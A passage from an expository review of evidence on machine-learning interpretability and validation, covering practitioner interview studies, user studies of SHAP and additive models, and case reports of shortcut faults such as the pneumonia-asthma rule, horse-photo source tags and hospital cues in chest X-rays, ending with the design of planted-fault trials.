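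Even a prospective AUROC does not show whether patients are better off. In Houston, Ostermayer and colleagues found that version 1 flagged only 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, with a median warning time of zero minutes. They concluded that it added little to what doctors already knew, but they couldn't assess what happened to the patients.

MetroHealth tested version 1 of the Epic sepsis model in a randomised trial in its emergency department. Alerts went to pharmacists as well as to doctors and other clinicians. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that patients whose doctors received the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital. Epic's director of nursing says the antibiotics came almost an hour sooner. Because the trial selected at random which patients' alerts staff saw, differences in hospitals,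 definitions of sepsis or doctors' habits can't easily explain the result. The trial tested the alerts together with the pharmacists who acted on them, so a hospital that installed the same model without those pharmacists might not see the same benefit.

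## Interviews and surveys on what practitioners need

Researchers have asked developers and users of models what they wished they had known, mostly in long interviews with a few dozen volunteers. Hospital records can show that a sepsis model raised too many false alarms, but they don't contain this information. Two early studies, done before large language models were common, covered companies that used ordinary prediction models.

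### What companies wanted from explanations

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The interviewers asked what went wrong when they built and deployed models, and then whether explainability would help. The second question encourages people to say yes, so the problems they described are better evidence than their hopes that explainability would solve them.

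Most of the practitioners struggled with debugging. They wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs, and for which kinds of input its performance was below average. Several worried about drift after deployment and wanted to be warned of it. Companies whose decisions affected customers wanted reasons that they could give those customers and that would satisfy regulators. In finance, every model also had to pass an internal audit.

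Better tests would meet several of these needs. Subgroup scores show where a model does badly, and comparing new inputs with the training data reveals some kinds of drift. The financial firms wanted to change an input slightly and see how far the output moved, which is a stress test. But one organisation could already measure how much each feature was drifting. It wanted to know which drifting features affected the model's output most, and answering that requires information about how the model uses its inputs.

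The other 30 or so interviewees described how their organisations used explanations. About a third were executives, about half were researchers or engineers, and the rest were professors who had advised companies. The most common users were the engineers who built the models, who mainly used explanations to check a model before release. Of eight deployed uses that Bhatt and colleagues list, five served engineers. The other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None served the people whose loans or insurance depended on the model. Interviewees said that explanations often contradicted domain experts, that some took too long to compute, and that some could leak private training data.

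Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 people from 20 companies for an average of 52 minutes each. The researchers started with acquaintances, asked for further names, and invited people who had dealt with interpretability problems or had to explain models to others. Nearly all of the interviewees thought interpretability mattered, which is unsurprising given how they were recruited.

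Their answers cover the gap between validation and real-world performance more fully. Many said that aggregate statistics were not enough to validate a model. A doctor who worked with a model that predicted patients' risk of death wanted above all to prevent catastrophic errors, such as failing to treat a critically ill patient. Someone with medical knowledge has to define such errors before a test can count them.

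Many also said that problems appeared only after a model was in production. One engineer described trying to work out whether a fault was in the model or in the software around it. An explanation of the model covers only the first possibility.

These teams combined inspection with testing. They worked with domain experts to write test cases that a model had to get right, looked for unusual cases that might break it, and compared each new version with earlier ones. Some had tried LIME and were uneasy about it because its results changed with the random seed.

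Academic papers of the period had somewhat different priorities. By 2019, their most common stated aim was to provide information about a model's inner workings, followed by helping people reuse a model on other problems. Far fewer mentioned fairness, and hardly any mentioned privacy.

### What each role asks for

Hong and colleagues divide the people around a model into builders, "breakers" and consumers. Breakers are the domain experts, product managers and auditors who look for faults in it, and consumers use its outputs. The two studies together give this picture:

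| Role | What they want | Who told the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Causes of errors, warnings of drift, features to add or drop | Developers |
| Clinician | A few factors they can act on | One doctor, and technical staff at health companies |
| Loan representative | A reason for each refusal, and a way to reverse it | Technical staff and managers in finance |
| Auditor or lawyer | The meaning of every feature, and evidence that the model is sound and legal | The people who submit models to them |
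| Affected person | A reason for the decision | Companies that handle their complaints |

The last column shows a serious weakness. Three years after Lipton complained that few researchers ask doctors, most of the evidence about doctors was still second-hand. Neither study interviewed people as the subjects of a model's decisions.

Some of these needs conflict. A data scientist working on patient care reported that doctors wanted the five things they always look at and would find a ranking of 200 features useless. An auditor, however, may need all 200. In *Gamut*, a study built around an interactive tool for exploring models, data scientists also had to balance simplicity against completeness when explaining a model to different audiences.

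A bank's loan representatives want to approve more loans, so they look for explanations that suggest how to turn a refusal into an approval. The bank's auditors want to know whether the refusal was justified. An explanation detailed enough to help the representatives could also help a borrower game the model.

Another conflict is between explanations that experts accept and explanations that reveal faults. Many of the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues studied treated expert judgement as the standard for a good explanation, and tried to minimise how far explanations differed from it. But if a model relies on a scanner's tag, an accurate explanation will differ from what a radiologist expects. An organisation that keeps only explanations its experts agree with will discard the most useful ones. The engineers in the same study did better by treating a difference as a reason to investigate.

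Many of the practitioners Hong and colleagues interviewed said that convincing coworkers to trust a model often took priority over understanding it themselves. That is a problem because an explanation can be convincing without being accurate. One head of machine learning found a safer way to win trust when her team constrained a model so that a higher grade average or law-school test score could never lower its output. Users could rely on that guarantee without understanding the rest of the model.

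Interviews are good evidence of what people want and how they do their jobs, but poor evidence that a tool works. A data scientist who says an explanation revealed the cause of a fault may be wrong about the cause, so some researchers have watched people use the tools.

### Watching data scientists use the tools

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues asked six data scientists at a large technology company what commonly went wrong in their work. They then built those problems into a task for 11 others, using 1994 US census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000.

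One fault concerned missing values, which analysts often fill in with an average. The researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the dataset. The model then predicted unusually high incomes for 38-year-olds. The held-out examples presumably had the same fault, so the accuracy of about 90% did not reveal it.

Six participants had a generalised additive model, a transparent model that adds up a separate curve for each feature:

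score = f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(hours worked) + …

Anyone can plot f₁ and see the spike at 38. The other five had an opaque model and SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features. SHAP does this with a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players.

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, although the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. That average overstates what they learned from the plots, because ten of the 11 doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, which they could have guessed without a plot. Four of the problems were flaws in the data itself, and participants noticed those only 11 times out of a possible 44. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike at 38, had no idea what caused it, and decided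 that it made sense because the explanation showed it so clearly.

Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model, but they were not significantly less willing to deploy it. Overall, about two-thirds of respondents rated the model as ready for deployment. One would have deployed it because the performance figures looked good, so for that person the explanation added nothing to the held-out score.

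Everyone in these two studies had an interpretability tool, so the results can't show whether people would have done better without one. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, with 119 practitioners. Those with tools spent a fifth as long on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model than those without.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore records of the Titanic's passengers with SHAP. Their first call for participants brought 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge, but most of the people they then interviewed knew less than expected from their scores and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers therefore recruited again through trusted networks.

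The novices based their whole account of the data on SHAP's plots and rarely checked it by other means. One correctly concluded from a plot that women had been more likely than men to survive the Titanic, but another concluded the opposite.

The experts began with their own hypotheses, glanced at SHAP, and often wrote their own code instead. This kept them from relying too much on the tool but also led them to miss things. When the plots suggested that unusual data points had biased the model, several experts blamed SHAP, and only two recognised that the problem lay in the data or the model. Even an accurate explanation is of little use if readers think the problem it reveals is an error in the explanation.

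Novices averaged 81% and experts 74% on ten questions about the data and the model. With so few people and such varied scores, that difference could easily be due to chance. All the participants were between 21 and 30, so the experts were experienced only compared with the novices, and people with 20 years in the job may behave differently.

### When two explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used explanation methods in their daily work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most looked at the top five to ten features and said two methods disagreed if they listed different features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs.

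From these answers, Krishna and colleagues built several measures of agreement. The simplest is the share of the top k features that two explanations A and B have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

If two lists of five features share three, the agreement is 0.6. A stricter version counts a feature only if both methods give it the same rank.

Agreement between methods varied widely with the type of data. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods gave fewer than 10% of their top words the same rank. For photographs divided into regions, LIME and a version of SHAP shared 95% of their top regions. Another dataset, on criminal defendants, had only seven features, so any two lists of the top five must share at least three. Feature agreement therefore can't fall below 0.6 on this dataset, and a moderately high value is weak evidence that the methods agree.

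Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct, because they may measure different things. Suppose a lender's score is 2a + b, and an applicant has a = 1 and b = 10. One method, the gradient, measures how fast the score changes with each feature, which gives 2 for a and 1 for b. Another multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, which gives 2 for a and 10 for b, so the ranking reverses. A user who wants to know why the applicant's score is high needs the second method. To decide which feature to change, they need the first, along with some idea of how easily each feature can change.

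Few people in the study chose a method in this way. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 other people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, and asked which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's general reputation, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. People who choose explanations this way are unlikely to learn from them that their intuition is wrong.

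The researchers also asked participants about disagreements in their own work, which 14 had encountered. Seven of these resolved the disagreements with personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and two suggested measuring how faithfully each explanation matched the model. The paper reports that 86% of responses showed either arbitrary rules or no solution, which is the first two groups combined, or 12 of the 14 people.

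*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. Data scientists would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. Agreement is useful evidence only if there is independent reason to think the methods are accurate.

### Language models

Interviews about language models are scarcer and address a different problem. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) is based on hour-long interviews, held between June and August 2024, with 12 practitioners who evaluate systems built on language models. The interviews covered the difficulties practitioners had in using publicly available tests for representational harms, such as outputs that stereotype or demean a social group.

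In that study, interpretability is a quality of a good test, meaning that the people who receive its results can understand them. This is a request for better measurement, which could be met without looking inside the model. The researchers caution that 12 interviews can identify difficulties but not show how common they are. They also chose people whose job is evaluation, who would naturally talk about tests.

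Tools that look inside language models have hardly been studied in the workplace. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents a tool that explains the results of component analyses. Its user study collected participants' own ratings after short sessions, and the paper leaves longer use in professional settings to future work. Such ratings deserve caution, since the data scientists who missed most of the faults in the census data also rated their understanding highly.

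### The field's assessment of itself

Orgad and colleagues think interpretability researchers have been judging their work by the wrong standard. They propose judging it by whether it is actionable, meaning that it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability. An action counts only if someone would not have taken it without the insight. For example, a data scientist who looks at a plot and then deploys the model she would have deployed anyway has not acted on the explanation.

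They rate work on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a vague remark that the findings could inform safety research to exact instructions. Validation is how well someone has tested whether the action helps. Early studies of how language models store facts scored low on both, but later researchers built on them to develop methods for editing a model's stored facts, and those methods score high on both. Another success they cite is from chess, where researchers extracted new ideas from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

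They blame three kinds of barrier for the shortage of such cases. The first is incentives, since researchers can publish a new method without demonstrating a use for it, and reviewers may dismiss practical work as mere engineering. The second is weak methodology. Many studies use small models and artificial tasks, or compare interpretability methods only with one another. When researchers included ordinary alternatives in a benchmark called AxBench, prompting and further training often changed a language model's behaviour more effectively than interpretability methods did.

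The third barrier is deployment. Few outsiders have the expertise these methods require, and most of the methods need access to a model's weights. Many of the most powerful models are proprietary, so outside auditors can't use most of these methods on them, just as hospitals couldn't read the weights of Epic's first sepsis model.

One of their figures comes from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where at least one reviewer flagged 21.8% of the submitted papers as insufficiently actionable. This figure is hard to interpret. The workshop's theme probably attracted unusually practical papers, which suggests that the share is higher elsewhere. But the figure may also overstate the problem, because reviewers were looking for this particular fault and a paper counted even if only one of them flagged it.

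Some researchers reject the standard itself. David Bau defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet tell which techniques will turn out to be useful. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work has value and ask only that the field keep track of what its findings allow people to do. They also concede that practitioners will want decisive evidence that interpretability outperforms the alternatives with little extra effort, and that many lines of research still lack such evidence.

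## Case reports of faults found by inspecting a model

In a few well-documented cases, someone inspected what a model relied on and found a serious fault despite its good held-out score. The best-known case comes from a mid-1990s American project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and repeats the work with a newer kind of model.

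### Pneumonia and asthma

The project was meant to let hospitals admit pneumonia patients at high risk of death and treat the others at home. The team compared several methods on past patients' records, and neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still judged the networks too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

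Their reason came from another method in the comparison, a program that learned if-then rules. On one dataset, it learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk of death below that of other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld that care from people who needed it.

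The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as deleting the asthma feature or retraining without asthma patients. But they were worried about the patterns they didn't know about. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care, and a network might have learned to send them home too. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the team could find that weight and change it.

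### Why a random split confirms the rule

No held-out score could have exposed the problem, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the records include 1,000 asthma patients, of whom 5% died after intensive care but 20% would have died at home. A random 70:30 split puts about 700 of them in the training set, with about 35 deaths, and 300 in the test set, with about 15 deaths. A model that learns the 5% risk from the training set will be right about the test set. The hospital needs the 20% figure, but a model that gave it would predict 60 deaths among the test patients instead of 15, and would score worse.

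The records allow a model to estimate one quantity, and the hospital needs another:

- the records give P(death | asthma, the care doctors chose)
- the decision requires P(death | asthma, sent home)

More records of the same kind make the estimate of the first more precise. External validation wouldn't help much either, because doctors at other hospitals also take asthma seriously. D'Amour and colleagues call this structural conflict, where the best model for the data is the wrong one to use. The direct test would be to send some asthma patients home at random and count the deaths, but Caruana (2017) points out in a talk that this would be unethical.

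Whether the rule is a fault depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unedited model correct for insurers, who want to know how patients fare under the care they actually get. But the model needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

A different kind of test could have exposed the asthma rule without inspecting the network's internals. A tester could change "asthma" from no to yes in real patients' records and see the predicted risk fall. The later version of the data has only 46 features, so a tester could do this for each one and give a doctor the list of effects, and the doctor would not have to think of asthma in advance. Such a list is close to a post-hoc explanation, since LIME also works by changing inputs and recording what the model does. The dispute between testing and explaining is therefore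 partly about what to call the same procedure. Checking features one at a time could still miss effects that appear only in combination, and checking every pair of the 46 features would mean testing 1,035 pairs.

### A model that doctors can edit

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They kept the original split of 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing. Their model is a generalised additive model, like the transparent one in Kaur and colleagues' census task, with some terms for pairs of features:

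s = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here s is the log odds of death, β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for two features. The training procedure fits the curves first, then searches for pairs of features that account for the remaining error. The final model had 46 curves and ten surfaces, and a person can plot all 56. The probability of death is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

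This model had the highest AUROC of those they compared, 0.858, against 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. It performed about as well as the 1990s neural network, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset. The differences are small, but using a readable model did not reduce performance here.

The plot for asthma showed the old pattern, a negative contribution to risk. For a patient whose other terms sum to −2.2, a risk of 10%, an asthma term of −0.3 brings the total to −2.5 and the predicted risk to 7.6%. Deleting the term returns the risk to 10%, and changing it to +0.3 raises the risk to 13%. Caruana and colleagues centre every term so that it averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't bias the other predictions. The editor can't determine from the data how far above zero the asthma term should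 be, so a doctor has to supply the number. The repair will also tend to lower the held-out score slightly, because the test patients received the same intensive care as the training patients.

The plots also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s team had missed this. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Caruana, the old program had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease. Removing the asthma problem from the neural network would therefore probably have left others behind, as the team had feared. Caruana and colleagues present these patterns as something to investigate and don't claim to have confirmed the cause.

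Another plot exposed a fault in the data. The heart-rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. For 91% of patients, the hospitals had entered the rate as 0 because it was normal or unmeasured. If a new record system sent the model a true rate of 80, the model would be predicting in a range where it had no data. The test patients' rates were coded the same way, so the held-out score could not reveal the problem.

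A person can read every term in a model with 56 terms. In the same paper, Caruana and colleagues built a hospital readmission model with 4,456 terms from 3,956 features. Its AUROC was 0.783, almost identical to that of boosted trees. To show that people could understand the model, they presented the six most important terms for each of three patients. That may help a doctor with one patient, but it is much less thorough than the term-by-term reading that found the asthma problem. They also warn that the curves show correlations, and that adding or removing a related feature can change a curve.

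### The horse photographs

Researchers often call a model that relies on a shortcut a Clever Hans, after a horse whose owner believed it could understand questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the questioners' faces and failed when he couldn't see them. Covering the face was a stress test that relied only on Hans's behavior.

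The best-known machine equivalent also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs with 20 categories of object. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small image patches as statistics. The score was average precision, which is 100 if a classifier ranks every photograph of a horse above every photograph without one.

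| Category | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 |
| Cow | 47.60 | 61.10 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 |
| Dog | 42.28 | 76.17 |

To see what each classifier relied on, they used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the model's output f(x) and passes it backwards through each layer, dividing it among the inputs, until every pixel p has a share Rₚ. The shares add up to the output:

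Σ Rₚ = f(x)

A heatmap of the shares shows which parts of the picture counted most. For the neural network, these were the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, the heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, over a small source tag. The researchers looked through the dataset and found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs. The classifier no longer detected a horse in one photograph after they edited out the tag, and it detected a horse in a picture of a sports car in a meadow after they pasted the tag onto it.

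The tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade in a benchmark that many researchers used. A random split can't expose them, because both parts contain tagged horses. The scores did contain a clue, since the older classifier trailed the neural network by 13 to 34 points on cows, sheep and dogs but almost matched it on horses. Testing on horse photographs from another source would probably have lowered the classifier's score, but a low score alone wouldn't have identified the tag as the cause. Many of the other horse photographs came from riding competitions, and the classifier also relied on the hurdles.

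*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) claims that, in the extreme case, an explanation can reveal such a fault from a single test image, but this depends on the image. Four out of five horse photographs had no tag, so someone picking at random would need to look at 14 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one tag.

The neural network, which had seemed sound compared with the Fisher vector classifier, also used a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed it when they examined the network's heatmaps for all 20 categories. They found it later with a program that groups similar heatmaps, so that a person can review a few groups instead of thousands of images. One group contained aeroplane photographs that the network recognised partly by their padding, the strips that software adds to make a picture square. The padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue, and changing the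 padding method strongly affected the network's output.

### Hospital cues in chest X-rays

In a medical imaging study, testing revealed the problem before inspection did. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. A network trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from those sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

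About 34% of the Mount Sinai images had signs of pneumonia, against about 1% of the NIH images, so recognising the hospital was very useful for predicting pneumonia. Across the two sources, about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the images without it came from the NIH. A rule that only ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image has an AUROC equal to the average of those two shares, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images.

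Subgroup scores would have been enough to raise the alarm. The same network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, so much of the 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues then built training sets in which only the pneumonia rates differed:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
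| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network with the lowest held-out score had the highest score in Indiana. The Indiana set had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the scores there are imprecise, but the pattern is clear.

Inspection helped to explain how a network could recognise a hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the source of an image, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its heatmaps were bright over a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Erasing the token wouldn't have solved the problem, because when they divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough for the network to identify the source with at least 95% confidence. These results show that the images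 contained information about their source, but they don't prove that the pneumonia network used the token.

External validation could also have missed a related problem inside Mount Sinai. A network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that one type stored its images with black and white reversed. They discovered this by looking at the images, which requires neither a new test nor inspecting the model.

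Other researchers later tried a repair. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a classifier trained so that its output didn't depend on the direction from which the X-ray was taken, which often reflects how ill the patient is. The paper reports better results at outside hospitals than with standard training. Someone has to name the confounding factor first, but the method doesn't require a heatmap.

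### COVID-19 and the letters on the film

Early in the pandemic, many groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network in the usual way, using 408 positive images from a collection that volunteers had gathered from scientific papers and websites, and negative images from the NIH. Any difference between the two collections, medical or not, therefore predicted the label. The network did very well on held-out images but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

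They looked for the cause only after that, using heatmaps and a second technique. For the second, they trained one network to redraw negative images until another network couldn't tell them from positive ones, then looked at what the first network had changed. Both methods pointed to the lungs, where signs of disease should be, but also to the image borders and to the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the collections.

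DeGrave and colleagues also swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None affected the positive image as much, and only four affected the negative image as much. This stress test is much better evidence than a heatmap, though the idea for it came from the heatmaps.

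They also conclude that some shortcuts work in more than one hospital, which counts against relying on external validation alone. The position of a patient's shoulders differed between positive and negative images in both the American and the Spanish data, and moving the shoulders in an image changed the network's answer. So part of the network's remaining performance in Spain may also have had nothing to do with disease, though the researchers didn't directly measure how much.

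Later tools look for this kind of fault in the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19* describes classifiers that each respond to one possible shortcut, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier separates the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The classifiers found both shortcuts in a popular public dataset and neither in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* offers software that checks large image collections and flags images for people to review. Both approaches need a list of things to look for, and neither looks inside a diagnostic model.

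Fomin's 2026 study of filters for malicious prompts also found the fault by testing, before inspecting the model. Leaving whole datasets out of training exposed a weakness that a random split had hidden. Fomin then used a sparse autoencoder to label suspect features, but this didn't lead to a repair.

### If the tests are weak, improve them

These cases give critics of interpretability an obvious reply. If a held-out score misses a fault, the remedy is a test that catches it.

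Maya Krishnan makes a philosophical version of this argument in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She objects that nobody has a clear account of what interpretability is, and that people want it mainly as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision. She thinks they should pursue those aims directly, and that opening the model is only one way to do so. The X-ray study by Zech and colleagues supports her. They needed to know whether the network would work at another hospital, and they found out by testing it on images from one. The pneumonia team had an equally clear aim, to avoid harming patients, but couldn't turn it into a test because they didn't know which patients were at risk.

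In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argues from medical practice that careful validation of a system's accuracy in its intended use should come before an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and plausible theories have often misled them. But the trials doctors rely on to accept a drug record what happens to patients who take it, while a held-out score measures only agreement with past data. A trial of the pneumonia network would have met London's standard, and the project had planned a clinical trial. The asthma rule gave the team a reason to keep the network out of it. Without that warning, asthma patients might have come to harm before the trial exposed the fault.

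Lipton rejects the argument that human decisions are opaque too, since people explain their actions and ask others to do the same. He also asks what exactly doctors won't accept. One answer comes from the pneumonia project, whose team could have accepted an opaque model with a known fault, because they knew how to repair it, but not one with an unknown number of other faults. Lipton also notes that a linear model's simplicity doesn't reveal what in the world its predictions depend on. For example, the asthma weight showed that asthma lowered predicted risk, but the doctors had to work out why.

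Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that post-hoc explanations can't reassure a doctor about a prediction for an individual patient. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but the doctor has to guess what mattered there and usually assumes a sensible reason. They recommend rigorous validation instead, though they accept that explanations can help developers find faults. The cases here fit this view, since no doctor caught any of the faults by reading the explanation for one patient. The pneumonia team read a general rule and knew how hospitals treated asthma patients. Zech and colleagues relied on images from another hospital and on retrained networks. In the horse and COVID-19 cases, the convincing evidence came from altering the images.

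### Rudin's case for transparent models

Cynthia Rudin agrees with much of this criticism but draws a different conclusion. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. Even an explanation that predicts the model's outputs well may use different features from the model. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race had an effect, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin thinks it may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Heatmaps have a similar weakness. In one of her examples, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph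 look almost identical.

She would start with a model that people can read. She denies that this usually reduces accuracy when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions much more.

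A readable model can also help people catch errors in the data entered into it. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If each has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, the chance that a form contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. A held-out test on the same forms includes the effect of such errors in its average, but a defendant can't use it to find out whether his own form is wrong. Rudin reports that a three-rule model based on age and past crimes is about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant could check the simpler model by hand.

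The pneumonia case strongly supports Rudin's argument, because the additive model was as accurate as its rivals and reading it exposed several suspicious patterns. The image cases support her argument much less. The Fisher vector classifier ended in a linear model, but nobody could find the source tag by reading the weights, because the weights applied to statistical summaries of image patches. DeGrave and colleagues also tried a logistic regression on features from a neural network, and it lost as much performance at new hospitals as the full network. A simple formula is transparent only if the reader understands its inputs. The reader also needs access to the formula, which customers of the first Epic sepsis model didn't have, even though it was a logistic regression.

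### Questions that nobody thought to ask

Supporters of inspection also argue that better tests aren't enough, because a test checks only what someone thought to check. A tester who doesn't know about source tags won't think to paste one onto a picture of a car. The pneumonia team found the asthma rule without looking for it, and 20 years later Caruana found the chest-pain pattern the same way.

This is true of stress tests with a specific target, but less so of external validation. Testing a model on data from elsewhere can reveal faults that nobody imagined, as long as those faults behave differently in the new place. Nobody had to suspect the metal token for the network's score to fall at the Indiana hospitals. Such a test would have missed the asthma rule, because doctors everywhere treat asthma patients with care, and it partly missed the reliance on the position of the shoulders.

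Inspection can also miss faults, because the reader must recognise that something is wrong. Any doctor would question a model that treated asthma as protective, but if the input had been an obscure blood protein, a doctor might have taken the curve for a discovery. People who studied the aeroplane heatmaps by eye saw nothing odd about blue borders.

The two methods worked best one after the other. Researchers noticed the source tag and the side markers in a heatmap or a plot, then used altered images to confirm that the models relied on them. Inspection is most useful for finding such cues. Once a team knows about one, it can add the altered images to its standard tests and run them on every retrained model, with no further need for heatmaps.

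### The cases nobody publishes

Case reports show that inspection can find real faults, but not how often it does. They leave out the inspections that found nothing, so ten published successes could come from 20 attempts or from 20,000. A researcher can publish a paper about finding a source tag in a famous dataset, but probably not one about spending a month on ordinary-looking heatmaps.

Failures of inspection are also hard to count, because if a faulty model's heatmap looks reasonable, nobody may find the fault. Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered their own oversight only because they happened to try a second method. Inspection can also raise false alarms, as Rudin believes happened with COMPAS, and a company that rejects a good model because of a misleading plot has little reason to announce it.

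The published faults are also unusually easy to see. A tag, a metal token and a printed letter each occupy one spot in an image, so a heatmap can point to them. Zech and colleagues suspected that image compression and processing also revealed the hospital, but those traces are harder to point to because they cover the whole image. Most of the models were built for research using public data, so these cases provide little evidence about commercial products.

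None of these studies had a comparison group that spent the same time on better tests. The researchers also couldn't tell how many faults they had missed. To measure what a tool misses, researchers have to know in advance which faults a model has, and the surest way to know is to plant them.

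## Controlled trials of interpretability tools

In a planted-fault trial, researchers deliberately build a fault into a model. For example, they might paste a hospital's tag onto every X-ray in the training set that shows a disease, train a network on the set, and confirm that it relies on the tag. They then give the network and an interpretability tool to people or a software agent, and ask them whether the network is fit for use.

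A fair trial also needs a control group that examines the same models without the tool, since people may notice a fault from the predictions alone. And both groups have to examine some sound models, because a tool that made people suspicious of everything would appear to catch every fault. If D is the share of faulty models that a group rejects and F is the share of sound models it rejects, the benefit of the tool is

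(D − F with the tool) − (D − F without the tool)

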